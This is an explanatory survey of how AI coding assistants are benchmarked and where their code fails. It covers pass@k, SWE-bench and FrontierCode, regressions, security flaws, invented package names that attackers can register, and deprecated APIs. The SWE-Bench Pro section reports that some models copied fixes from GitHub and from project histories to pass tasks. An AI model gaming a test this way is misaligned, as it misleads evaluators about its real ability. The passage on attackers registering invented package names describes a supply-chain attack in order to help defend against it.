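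The formula with combinations is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true pass@k. Using the 30% success rate to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83 instead gives too low a value on average. The 30% is an estimate that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors don't cancel out because (1 − *p*)⁵ is a curve that bends upward.

A small current test shows how these measures can differ. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, apparently three per task, for a pass@1 of 92%. It solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once, for a pass@3 of 95%. Three of the five failed runs were on the task it never solved, and the other two were on one or two other tasks. It therefore solved 18 or 19 tasks every time, the figure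 that matters most to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it.

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a developer who asks once and gets one answer. A high pass@100 is useful only if something, usually a test suite, can pick out a correct answer from the hundred.

### From HumanEval to whole projects

Chen and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The model received a function's name, its inputs and a few lines describing what it should do, and had to write the body. About eight hidden tests per problem checked the result. OpenAI's Codex, an early model trained on code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it produced at least one passing answer for 70.2% of the problems.

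By 2024, the leading models solved more than 90% of HumanEval's problems on the first attempt, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. Because its problems ask for standalone functions, it also doesn't test much of what programmers do, such as finding existing code, following a project's conventions and making changes without breaking other code. Later benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for bug fixes, test models on real projects.

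Some current benchmarks are harder than everyday programming. For FrontierCS 2, released in December 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley took the code behind 48 published computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. An agent had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beat the original. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon on 26 each, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 22.

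The agents did this without seeing the deleted code, but everything that code depended on was still in place. The original had also run on known workloads, so although inventing a better algorithm is hard, the agents had a definite standard to beat.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

In ordinary projects, a change also has to satisfy the maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described the first version of Cognition's benchmark in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, and come with the project's guidelines on tests and style. The agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

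For each task, the maintainer wrote a rubric and decided which items are blockers, meaning faults that would stop the change from being merged. The checks take several forms:

- Test suites check that the new code works and that the old features still do. Because a good solution may use a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model can adapt the tests to fit it.
- Commands build the project and check its formatting.
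- The agent's own tests run on the original code, where they have to fail.
- Limits on the files and lines changed catch edits that have nothing to do with the request.
- A model judge reads the change for style, design and readability.

If a solution fails any blocker, its score is zero. Otherwise its score is Σ*wᵢxᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is the weight of rubric item *i* and *xᵢ* is 1 if the solution satisfies it and 0 if not. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the benchmark's second version, says the reported figure is an average over five runs. If three runs clear the blockers with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other two fail, the average is 0.48, although a maintainer could have merged 60% of the changes.

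Each task's author looked for loopholes by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. They also wrote a valid solution unlike the reference one and checked that it passed. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than in SWE-Bench Pro.

FrontierCode 2.0 followed in October. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The table shows each model's score at its best setting, except for Gemini 4 Carbon, whose score comes from its medium setting.

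| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led when the benchmark came out. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports the average score of 49.1% that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Because no run can score above 1 and blocked runs score 0, Fable 5.2 must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its runs, and probably in somewhat more. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would reject 51% of its changes.

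The eight models with scores on both versions are within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 but spread over 28 points on version 2.0. Differences between models are apparently easier to see when tasks involve larger changes and more requirements.

Giving a model more time to reason doesn't necessarily help. Fable 5.2 has several effort settings, which control how much work it does before it finishes. It cost an average of $6.72 per task at "High" and $44.70 at "Max", the highest setting, yet Franzen notes that it scored lower at "Max" than at the setting just below. Extra reasoning can help a model find a bug, but it may be less useful for guessing an unwritten preference, and it gives the model more chances to change things it should have left alone.

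Cognition sells a coding agent, and it keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in training data, so outsiders can't inspect the rubrics. It also judges code by the standard of maintainers of large open-source projects. Much of the code that fails would satisfy someone who just needs a script to rename 200 photos.

### Large projects with a fixed target

Some of the largest successes with generated code are rewrites, where the old program already defines what the new one has to do. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner described one in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Claude converted its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

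Describing half a million lines of code in a prompt would be an enormous task, but in a port the old code already serves as the description, including odd cases that no one would think to mention. Any difference in behavior between the old and new versions points to a bug. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) likewise credits the newer model with helping the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. These cases are weaker evidence of how chatbots perform on new products, where the developers are still finding out what they want.

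*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) tracked the everyday work of 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This suggests that the additional code was not full of serious faults.

Still, pull requests are an imperfect measure of output, because a developer told to produce twice as many can split each change in two. Reversals also reflect only the faults that somebody noticed and thought worth undoing. Clumsy code that works usually stays, and causes trouble months later when another developer has to change it.

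### Unstated requirements and poor structure

Code can do everything the prompt asks and still fail review, as in an example from Lu and colleagues. A C++ project printed its warnings from many places, and the task was to create one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8, the leading model at the time, found the warnings and replaced them. But when a warning ran over several lines, it sent only the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the error output.

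Users would see the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning would move to the file. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

The point of the task was to have a single place that controls warnings, and the solution didn't quite achieve that. Opus 4.8 made the same choice consistently, so it wasn't a chance result. Still, the rejection could be called harsh, since another maintainer might have merged the change and fixed those lines in a minute.

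Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent could infer from the prompt and the existing code. For instance, a prompt might describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part nearby has the same bug. The agent is expected to fix both, even though the prompt mentions only one. Agents are also commonly expected to reuse the project's existing functions and to write tests that would catch a mistake.

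A highly capable model can still lack this kind of judgment. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than the task calls for. This assessment is based on his impressions and feedback from other users rather than measurement, but it fits the benchmark results, where models do better when the task leaves less to infer.

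A developer can avoid some of these failures by naming a file whose style the new code should follow, listing what must not change, or asking the chatbot to state its assumptions before it writes code. In the date-range example, one sentence about neighboring ranges would have prevented the failure.

### Undefined names

The largest collection of ordinary chatbot code is CodeChat, the set of conversations behind *Developer-LLM Conversations*. The researchers checked the code with static analyzers, which look for faults without running it. In the first replies, 30.8% of Python snippets and 75.3% of JavaScript snippets used at least one variable they didn't define. Syntax errors were less common, appearing in 8.0% of Python snippets, 14.4% of JavaScript snippets and 9.4% of C++ snippets. For comparison, an earlier study found syntax errors in 20.0% of C and C++ snippets that people posted on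 Stack Overflow.

The figures for undefined variables probably overstate how much of the code was broken. Chatbots often return a fragment for the developer to insert into an existing file, and the variable may be defined there. JavaScript code also relies on names that the browser supplies, such as `document`, which an analyzer can report as undefined if it isn't configured for browser code. The analyzer also found import errors in 20.8% of the Python snippets, but these don't show that the model invented packages, since the same error can occur when a real library isn't installed on the researchers' computer.

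Longer conversations did not reliably improve the code. When a chatbot produced at least five successive versions of similar code, the share of Python versions with an undefined variable rose from 23.5% in the first to 32.8% in the fifth. Import errors fell slightly, from 48.3% to 44.6%, and in Java the share with missing comments fell from 78.1% to 63.4%. Undefined variables may have become more common because the model loses track of names as the conversation grows, or because later replies more often contain only the changed part of a program and leave out earlier definitions. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

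The newest of these conversations are more than a year old, so the rates don't describe current models. The chatbots also couldn't run the code. An agent that runs it gets an error if Python reaches an undefined name, but only then, so a mistake in a rarely used part of the program can survive if no test runs that part.

### Security flaws

The static analysis in the CodeChat study did not cover security flaws, which are harder to detect by checking whether a program works. For example, a chatbot could write a web page that looks up customers by name and inserts whatever the visitor types into a database command. The page would work for every name in the test suite, but an attacker could type part of a database command instead of a name and make the site reveal or delete its records. This is called SQL injection, and the standard remedy is to send the visitor's text to the database separately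 from the command.

In its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks. Each task was a short program with a missing part that could be written safely or unsafely, and the prompt did not mention security. Veracode scanned the completed code and found a security flaw in 45% of cases. About 20% of the relevant solutions allowed SQL injection, while 86% allowed cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser.

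Part of that difference may be due to context. Whether text is dangerous depends on where it came from, and that may not be clear from a short program. Veracode chose tasks in which these mistakes were possible, so the 45% is not an estimate for all generated code. Much ordinary code never handles text from strangers. Veracode also sells tools for finding such flaws.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) went further in *BaxBench* by running real exploits against the finished programs, as well as ordinary tests. They asked models to write 392 backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The best model at the time, o1, wrote working code for 62% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the programs that passed the ordinary tests. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the rates may be quite different today, but tests that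 include no attacks still can't detect these flaws.

Human-written code can also contain vulnerabilities, so it isn't a safe baseline. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, an agent checking the reference solutions found a vulnerability in code that a project had already accepted. Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people had reviewed the finding.

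## Fixing bugs

In the GitHub conversations, ChatGPT's answers were helpful about as often for bug fixes (66%) as for new code. Bug fixes have an extra risk because they change code that other parts of the program may rely on.

### The five steps of a fix

The first draft of the date-range function crashed when given the ranges January 1–5 and January 4–9. To fix a fault like this, someone first has to reproduce it by finding an input that reliably triggers it. Only overlapping ranges like these reach the faulty line, so the function could have worked for months before anyone noticed. They then have to locate the fault. Python's error message gives the line where the program stopped, which is sometimes far from the mistake. Next they diagnose the fault by working out why the code fails. Finally, they write a patch and check that it fixes the fault and breaks nothing else.

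The table compares a chatbot that receives a pasted error message with a coding agent that can run the program.

| Step | Plain chat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | The user does this | The agent runs the program, if the fault occurs on its machine |
| Locating | The model can do this only if the prompt contains the faulty code | The agent searches the codebase |
| Diagnosing | The model suggests a cause and the user confirms it | The agent can test its explanation by running code |
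| Patching | The model writes the patch and the user inserts it | The agent edits the files |
| Checking | The user runs the program and its tests | The agent runs tests, and the user judges whether they are enough |

An agent still needs help with bugs that appear only with a customer's data or on a particular phone. The user also has to explain the program's intended behavior if the bug report doesn't include it.

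### A fix that breaks another function

Suppose the project with the date-range function also contains this one, which stores a price for each merged range:

```python
def price_list(ranges, price):
    return {r: price(r) for r in merge_ranges(ranges)}
```

A developer pastes `merge_ranges` and its error message into a chat, but not `price_list`. The chatbot correctly explains that tuples can't change, and replaces `merged.append((start, end))` with `merged.append([start, end])` so that each range is a list, which can change. The function now returns January 1–9 instead of crashing.

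However, `price_list` uses each range as a dictionary key, and Python doesn't allow lists as keys. `price_list` now stops with the error "unhashable type: 'list'" whenever it receives ranges, including separate ones that worked before.

The missing context was the single line of `price_list`, which could not be inferred from the pasted code. A new test checking that the merged range ends on January 9 would pass, but a test of `price_list` with two separate ranges would have caught the problem, because it passed before the patch and fails afterwards. An agent could have run that test or searched the project for other uses of `merge_ranges`. Replacing the old tuple with a new one would have fixed the crash without affecting `price_list`.

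*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when users turned off automatic evaluation, it rejected ordinary points too. An AI tool called CodeStory tried to fix this by skipping the check whenever automatic evaluation was off. SymPy then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

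The cause was in another function, `im()`, which extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it returned a value that Python treats as true even when the imaginary part is zero. SymPy's developers changed the check to test explicitly for zero. A test would catch the bad patch only if it created an imaginary point with evaluation off and expected an error.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

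SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark for fixing bugs. Its 2,294 tasks come from issues that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one way of running the benchmark, in which the model can't look up the human fix because it has no access to the internet or the later version history.

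Two sets of hidden tests decide the result, as Epoch AI explains:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code because of the bug and should pass after the fix.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** already pass and should continue to do so. A failure here is a regression, meaning that the patch has broken something that worked.

A task's score is 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 if any test fails. The benchmark score is the share of tasks with a score of 1.

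A small difference between patches can decide the result. *FC-SWE* (2026) compares two patches for a crash in Django, a framework for building websites. The crash happened when a setting allowed zero passes through a loop, because the code set a flag only inside that loop. One patch moved the line that set the flag to before the loop. It passed the single fail-to-pass test but caused 30 regression failures, because the flag also had to be reset on each pass. The other patch set the flag before the loop, kept the reset inside it and caused no failures.

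Wang and colleagues point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix, not the project's whole test suite. They found a patch that changed how Django encodes session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests but failed another of Django's own tests because the existing decoding function could no longer read the encoded data.

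### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

Some SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark and published 500 of those as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability, and the best score reached 80.9%. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

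Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For instance, one task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one task described a single fault in a SymPy function, but its tests covered three.

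About 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) were therefore extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description alone, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly have scored much above 84%.

The issues and their fixes are public and had entered the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce fixes or task descriptions from memory for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and correctly recalled roughly which version of Django had introduced it. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had memorized more of the answers.

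### SWE-bench Pro and its successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. This benchmark from the company Scale AI has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks include new features as well as bug fixes, and many require changes to several files.

Early scores depended heavily on the software around the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 37.4% of tasks with only a command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's Codex agent. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing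 company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), presented in October by a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. When the team edited a task's instructions, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone. Agents can no longer reach the internet, and the final tests run on a fresh copy of the project. Blocking the internet matters because one leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it solved only 237 of them once GitHub was blocked.

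The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, including a harder subset of 51 on which several models had failed.

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
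| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks, so the benchmark can barely distinguish the strongest models any more. Some of these models may also have memorized the fixes, which were public before training.

Agents can fail a task because its instructions leave out a requirement. One task required a program to list the applications on a Mac. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample", and the instructions didn't mention removing ".app". Once the instructions included this requirement, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved the task. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every earlier configuration had failed the same 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

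### Patches that pass but are wrong

To find out how many passing patches are wrong, Wang and colleagues took 877 patches that three AI tools had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. When they ran every test the projects' developers had written, 68 patches (7.8%) failed.

They then used a language model to write tests that would pass with the AI patch and fail with the human one, or the reverse. These tests showed that 260 AI patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human ones. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behavior that differed. Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 met the request but broke something else.

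Extrapolating from this sample, they estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, counting all the undecided patches as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the figure would be about 31%.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for code that the original tests had missed, and tests designed to expose plausible but wrong patches. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But the new tests can also reject valid patches. Before the main evaluation, Yu and colleagues had to correct or remove tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to details of the human patch (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). Some of the 2,184 patches that the final tests rejected may still have been valid.

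### What maintainers thought of passing patches

Maintainers can object to a patch even if it works. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without being told which patches were human-written.

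Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR used that rate as a baseline. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34/68 = 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the scores from automated tests. METR concludes that even after this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

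Some patches didn't properly solve the issue or broke other code, while others were too long or ignored the project's conventions. FrontierCode later included objections like these in its scoring. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of bug fixes that developers rejected on GitHub, found other reasons for rejection, including misunderstood requirements, failed automated checks and bugs that were not a priority.

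The agents in METR's study had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches, so the result doesn't mean that agents can't write acceptable fixes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without their usual automated checks, and the issues were old.

### How often patches cause regressions

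Regression rates vary widely with the task and the model. In *TensorBench* (2026), where agents change a framework for calculations on large arrays of numbers, 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches broke at least one existing test, down from 27.1% for Claude 4.6. For OpenAI's Codex, the rate rose from 28.1% in version 5.3 to 36.7% in version 5.4, then fell to 23.6% in version 5.5. Codex solved more tasks with each version, so a model can get better at making requested changes while breaking existing code more often.

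Chatbots are usually much better at keeping existing tests passing than at getting failing tests to pass. In *WideSWE* (2026), which covers changes across several projects, bug fixes passed 31–75% of the tests that had to start passing and 93.8–99.9% of those that had to keep passing. Most existing tests probably have little to do with any one fix. Even so, a fix that keeps 99% of 300 tests passing breaks three of them.

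Small risks of breaking working code add up over a series of changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 series of 20 requests each, based on the histories of 140 Python projects. The requests included new features and fixes. Each model started every request in a new conversation, with the code it had left after the previous request. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on this measure, caused a previously passing test to fail at some point in 22.9% of its attempts at a series, compared with 42.8% for Kimi K3, the worst.

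If *r* is that share and every request carries the same independent risk, the risk per request is 1 − (1 − *r*)^(1/20), or 1.3% to 2.8%. The agents rarely detected the damage later. Only 14–33% of failing tests were passing again by the end, and requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often.

Studies of real projects disagree about whether agents' changes cause more trouble than human ones. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed pull requests of all kinds that popular projects merged in 2025. Of 4,505 agent pull requests with a full 30 days of later history, 4.5% needed a fix that the researchers could link to the original change. The odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects and period (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

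By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents introduced bugs at a similar rate to humans, and often a lower one. It identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "fail" in descriptions of changes, then traced the faulty code back to the change that introduced it. This can mistake routine edits for bug fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used people and a model judge to check whether each later change fixed the earlier one, which makes their result more convincing. Both methods miss bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

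### Helping agents catch their mistakes

Agents often stop because their own tests pass. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs by Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, up to the first test it ran successfully. In about half of the runs, the agent had chosen the same test file or module as the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches from those runs, 28% still failed the hidden tests, probably because the agent had only the old version of the file.

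Asking another model to review the code isn't reliable either. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge finished code without running the hidden tests, seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong solutions. The other three were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones.

In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tested an agent with and without a list of the tests related to each source file, using a small open model on 100 SWE-bench Verified issues. The agent's patches broke 562 existing tests (6.1%) without the list and 155 (1.8%) with it.

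Two issues account for 390 of the 407 failures avoided. In one, the number of broken tests fell from 322 to 12. In the other, the agent broke all 80 tests without the list and produced no patch with it. The share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall (26 of 86 without the list, 25 of 74 with it), so the experiment is weak evidence that such lists prevent regressions in general.

Telling agents about an actual failure has clearer benefits. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents repaired 8–30% of newly failing tests during the next request if nobody told them about a problem. After a single message that verification had failed, they repaired 28–60%. For the two models tested further, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong. However, the share of series in which a working test broke also rose by 3 to 9 percentage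 points.

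## Recommending libraries and APIs

Library requests drew more complaints than any other kind of request in the GitHub conversations, perhaps because a single recommendation requires several decisions. The chatbot has to choose a suitable library that exists and is still maintained. Its code has to work with the version the project uses, call a function that exists in that version, and pass the right arguments. The table shows a typical error for each decision.

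| Decision | Example of an error | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which library | `numpy.mean([3, 5, 10])` | NumPy is a large library for numerical work, and Python's own `statistics.mean` can average three numbers |
| Whether it exists | `npm install @ember/service` | The web framework Ember ships this module inside its main package, so there is nothing to install under this name |
| Which version | `torch==1.8.0` in the project's list of packages and `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)` in its code | The code needs version 1.9 or later of PyTorch, a machine learning library |
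| Which function | `torch.lstsq(B, A)` | PyTorch deprecated this function in version 1.9, meaning that its developers advise against it and plan to remove it |
| How to call it | `sns.violinplot(data=df, x="x", y="y", bw=1.5)` | In version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a library for charts, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` replace `bw` |

Some of these errors stop the program at once, while others go unnoticed. The NumPy line gives the right answer, and a deprecated function may work for years before an update removes it. An abandoned library can install and run normally even though nobody is fixing its security holes.

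### Invented package names

The npm command in the table fails, and nobody outside the Ember project can make it work, because only that project can publish packages whose names begin with `@ember/`. Most names have no such protection, and anyone can publish a package on npm, the main JavaScript registry, or on PyPI, its Python counterpart.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models recommend packages that don't exist. It covers 16 models, including three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 open models that anyone can download. Half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the other half were tasks that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 answers in Python and JavaScript.

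Only 7% of the answers contained an install command, so the researchers also showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed. They separately asked each model which packages the original task needed. They counted a name as invented if it was not in the registry's January 2024 package list.

Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% were invented. The rate averaged 5.2% for the GPT models and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, and the best open model, a small version of DeepSeek, had a rate of 13.63%. Few of the invented Python names were typos, since only 13.4% were within two characters of a real name. The names of real JavaScript packages made up 8.7% of the invented Python names.

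Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented names recur by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each prompt ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Names that a model produces often were more likely to enter this sample, so the 43% doesn't apply to every name a model might invent. The figure is still relevant to attacks, because an attacker would search for names in much the same way.

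An attacker can exploit invented package names without access to the model's weights or the victim's computer. They ask a chatbot common programming questions, note which recommended packages don't exist, and repeat the questions to see which of those names recur. They then publish a malicious package under one of them. When a developer asks a similar question and gets the same name, the install command succeeds and can run the attacker's code. If chatbots invented names at random each time, the attacker would have to register a huge number of them and hope that one came up again.

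Once the attacker has registered the name, the developer no longer gets the error message that would have exposed the mistake. Looking the name up in the registry doesn't help either, because the package is now there. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) covers this case by also counting a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training cutoff, since the model can't have learned about it.

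### Invented names from 2026 models

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same prompts in April 2026 and checked the package names they produced against the live registries in November.

| Model | Invented names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
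| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a higher rate per mention than the two Claude models but about the same rate as the Gemini and GPT models. So the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed, at least among leading models. Small open models may still have high rates. The best result is almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier, but the comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. GPT-5.4-mini returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which lowers its figure in the last column.

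The rates also depend on how researchers count invented names. In Python, the name in an import statement can differ from the name of the package. For example, the correct way to import the PyYAML package is `import yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted some such names as invented. Correcting this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' chatbots. The list was accidentally public for about six months, so Churilov could check whether publication attracted attackers. Someone registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in each group. The experiment was too small to detect anything but a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

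At least one of the newly registered packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. So attackers use names that chatbots suggest, though some of the people who registered names may have been researchers or defenders. These figures don't show how many developers installed a harmful package.

Retrieving a list of relevant real packages and giving it to the model reduces package hallucination. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), this cut the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger reduction by fine-tuning a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only valid packages. Its hallucination rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its pass@1 on HumanEval also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

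A program outside the model can check the packages instead. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks a coding agent's changes to the file listing a project's packages and blocks invented names and outdated versions before the agent can save them. This works however often the model makes these mistakes, but a check that only confirms that a name exists would accept an invented name that an attacker had already registered.

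### Functions that change between versions

Chatbots also have trouble with real libraries, because library developers rename functions, change arguments and remove old features. PyTorch deprecated `torch.gels` in favor of `torch.lstsq` in August 2019, then deprecated that in favor of `torch.linalg.lstsq` in June 2021. Public code from those years contains all three, so training data drawn from it includes three names for much the same operation.

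If a library renames part of its API after a model's training cutoff, the model can't know the new name unless somebody puts it in the context. Releases from shortly before the cutoff can also be difficult, because few people had written code for them by then. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites earlier research in which models were less accurate on recent versions with little coverage in the training data.

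Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, studied 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements in eight Python libraries. They collected 28,125 real pieces of code that used one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and asked seven models to write the next line. Their main measure was

deprecated usage rate = *D* / (*D* + *R*),

where *D* is the number of completions with the deprecated function and *R* the number with its replacement.

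The models chose deprecated functions in 25–38% of cases overall, but the rate depended heavily on the surrounding code. It was 70–90% when the original code used the deprecated function and only 9–18% when it used the replacement. A developer who pastes in an old file is therefore likely to get more outdated code back, which may be right if the project still runs on an old version of the library.

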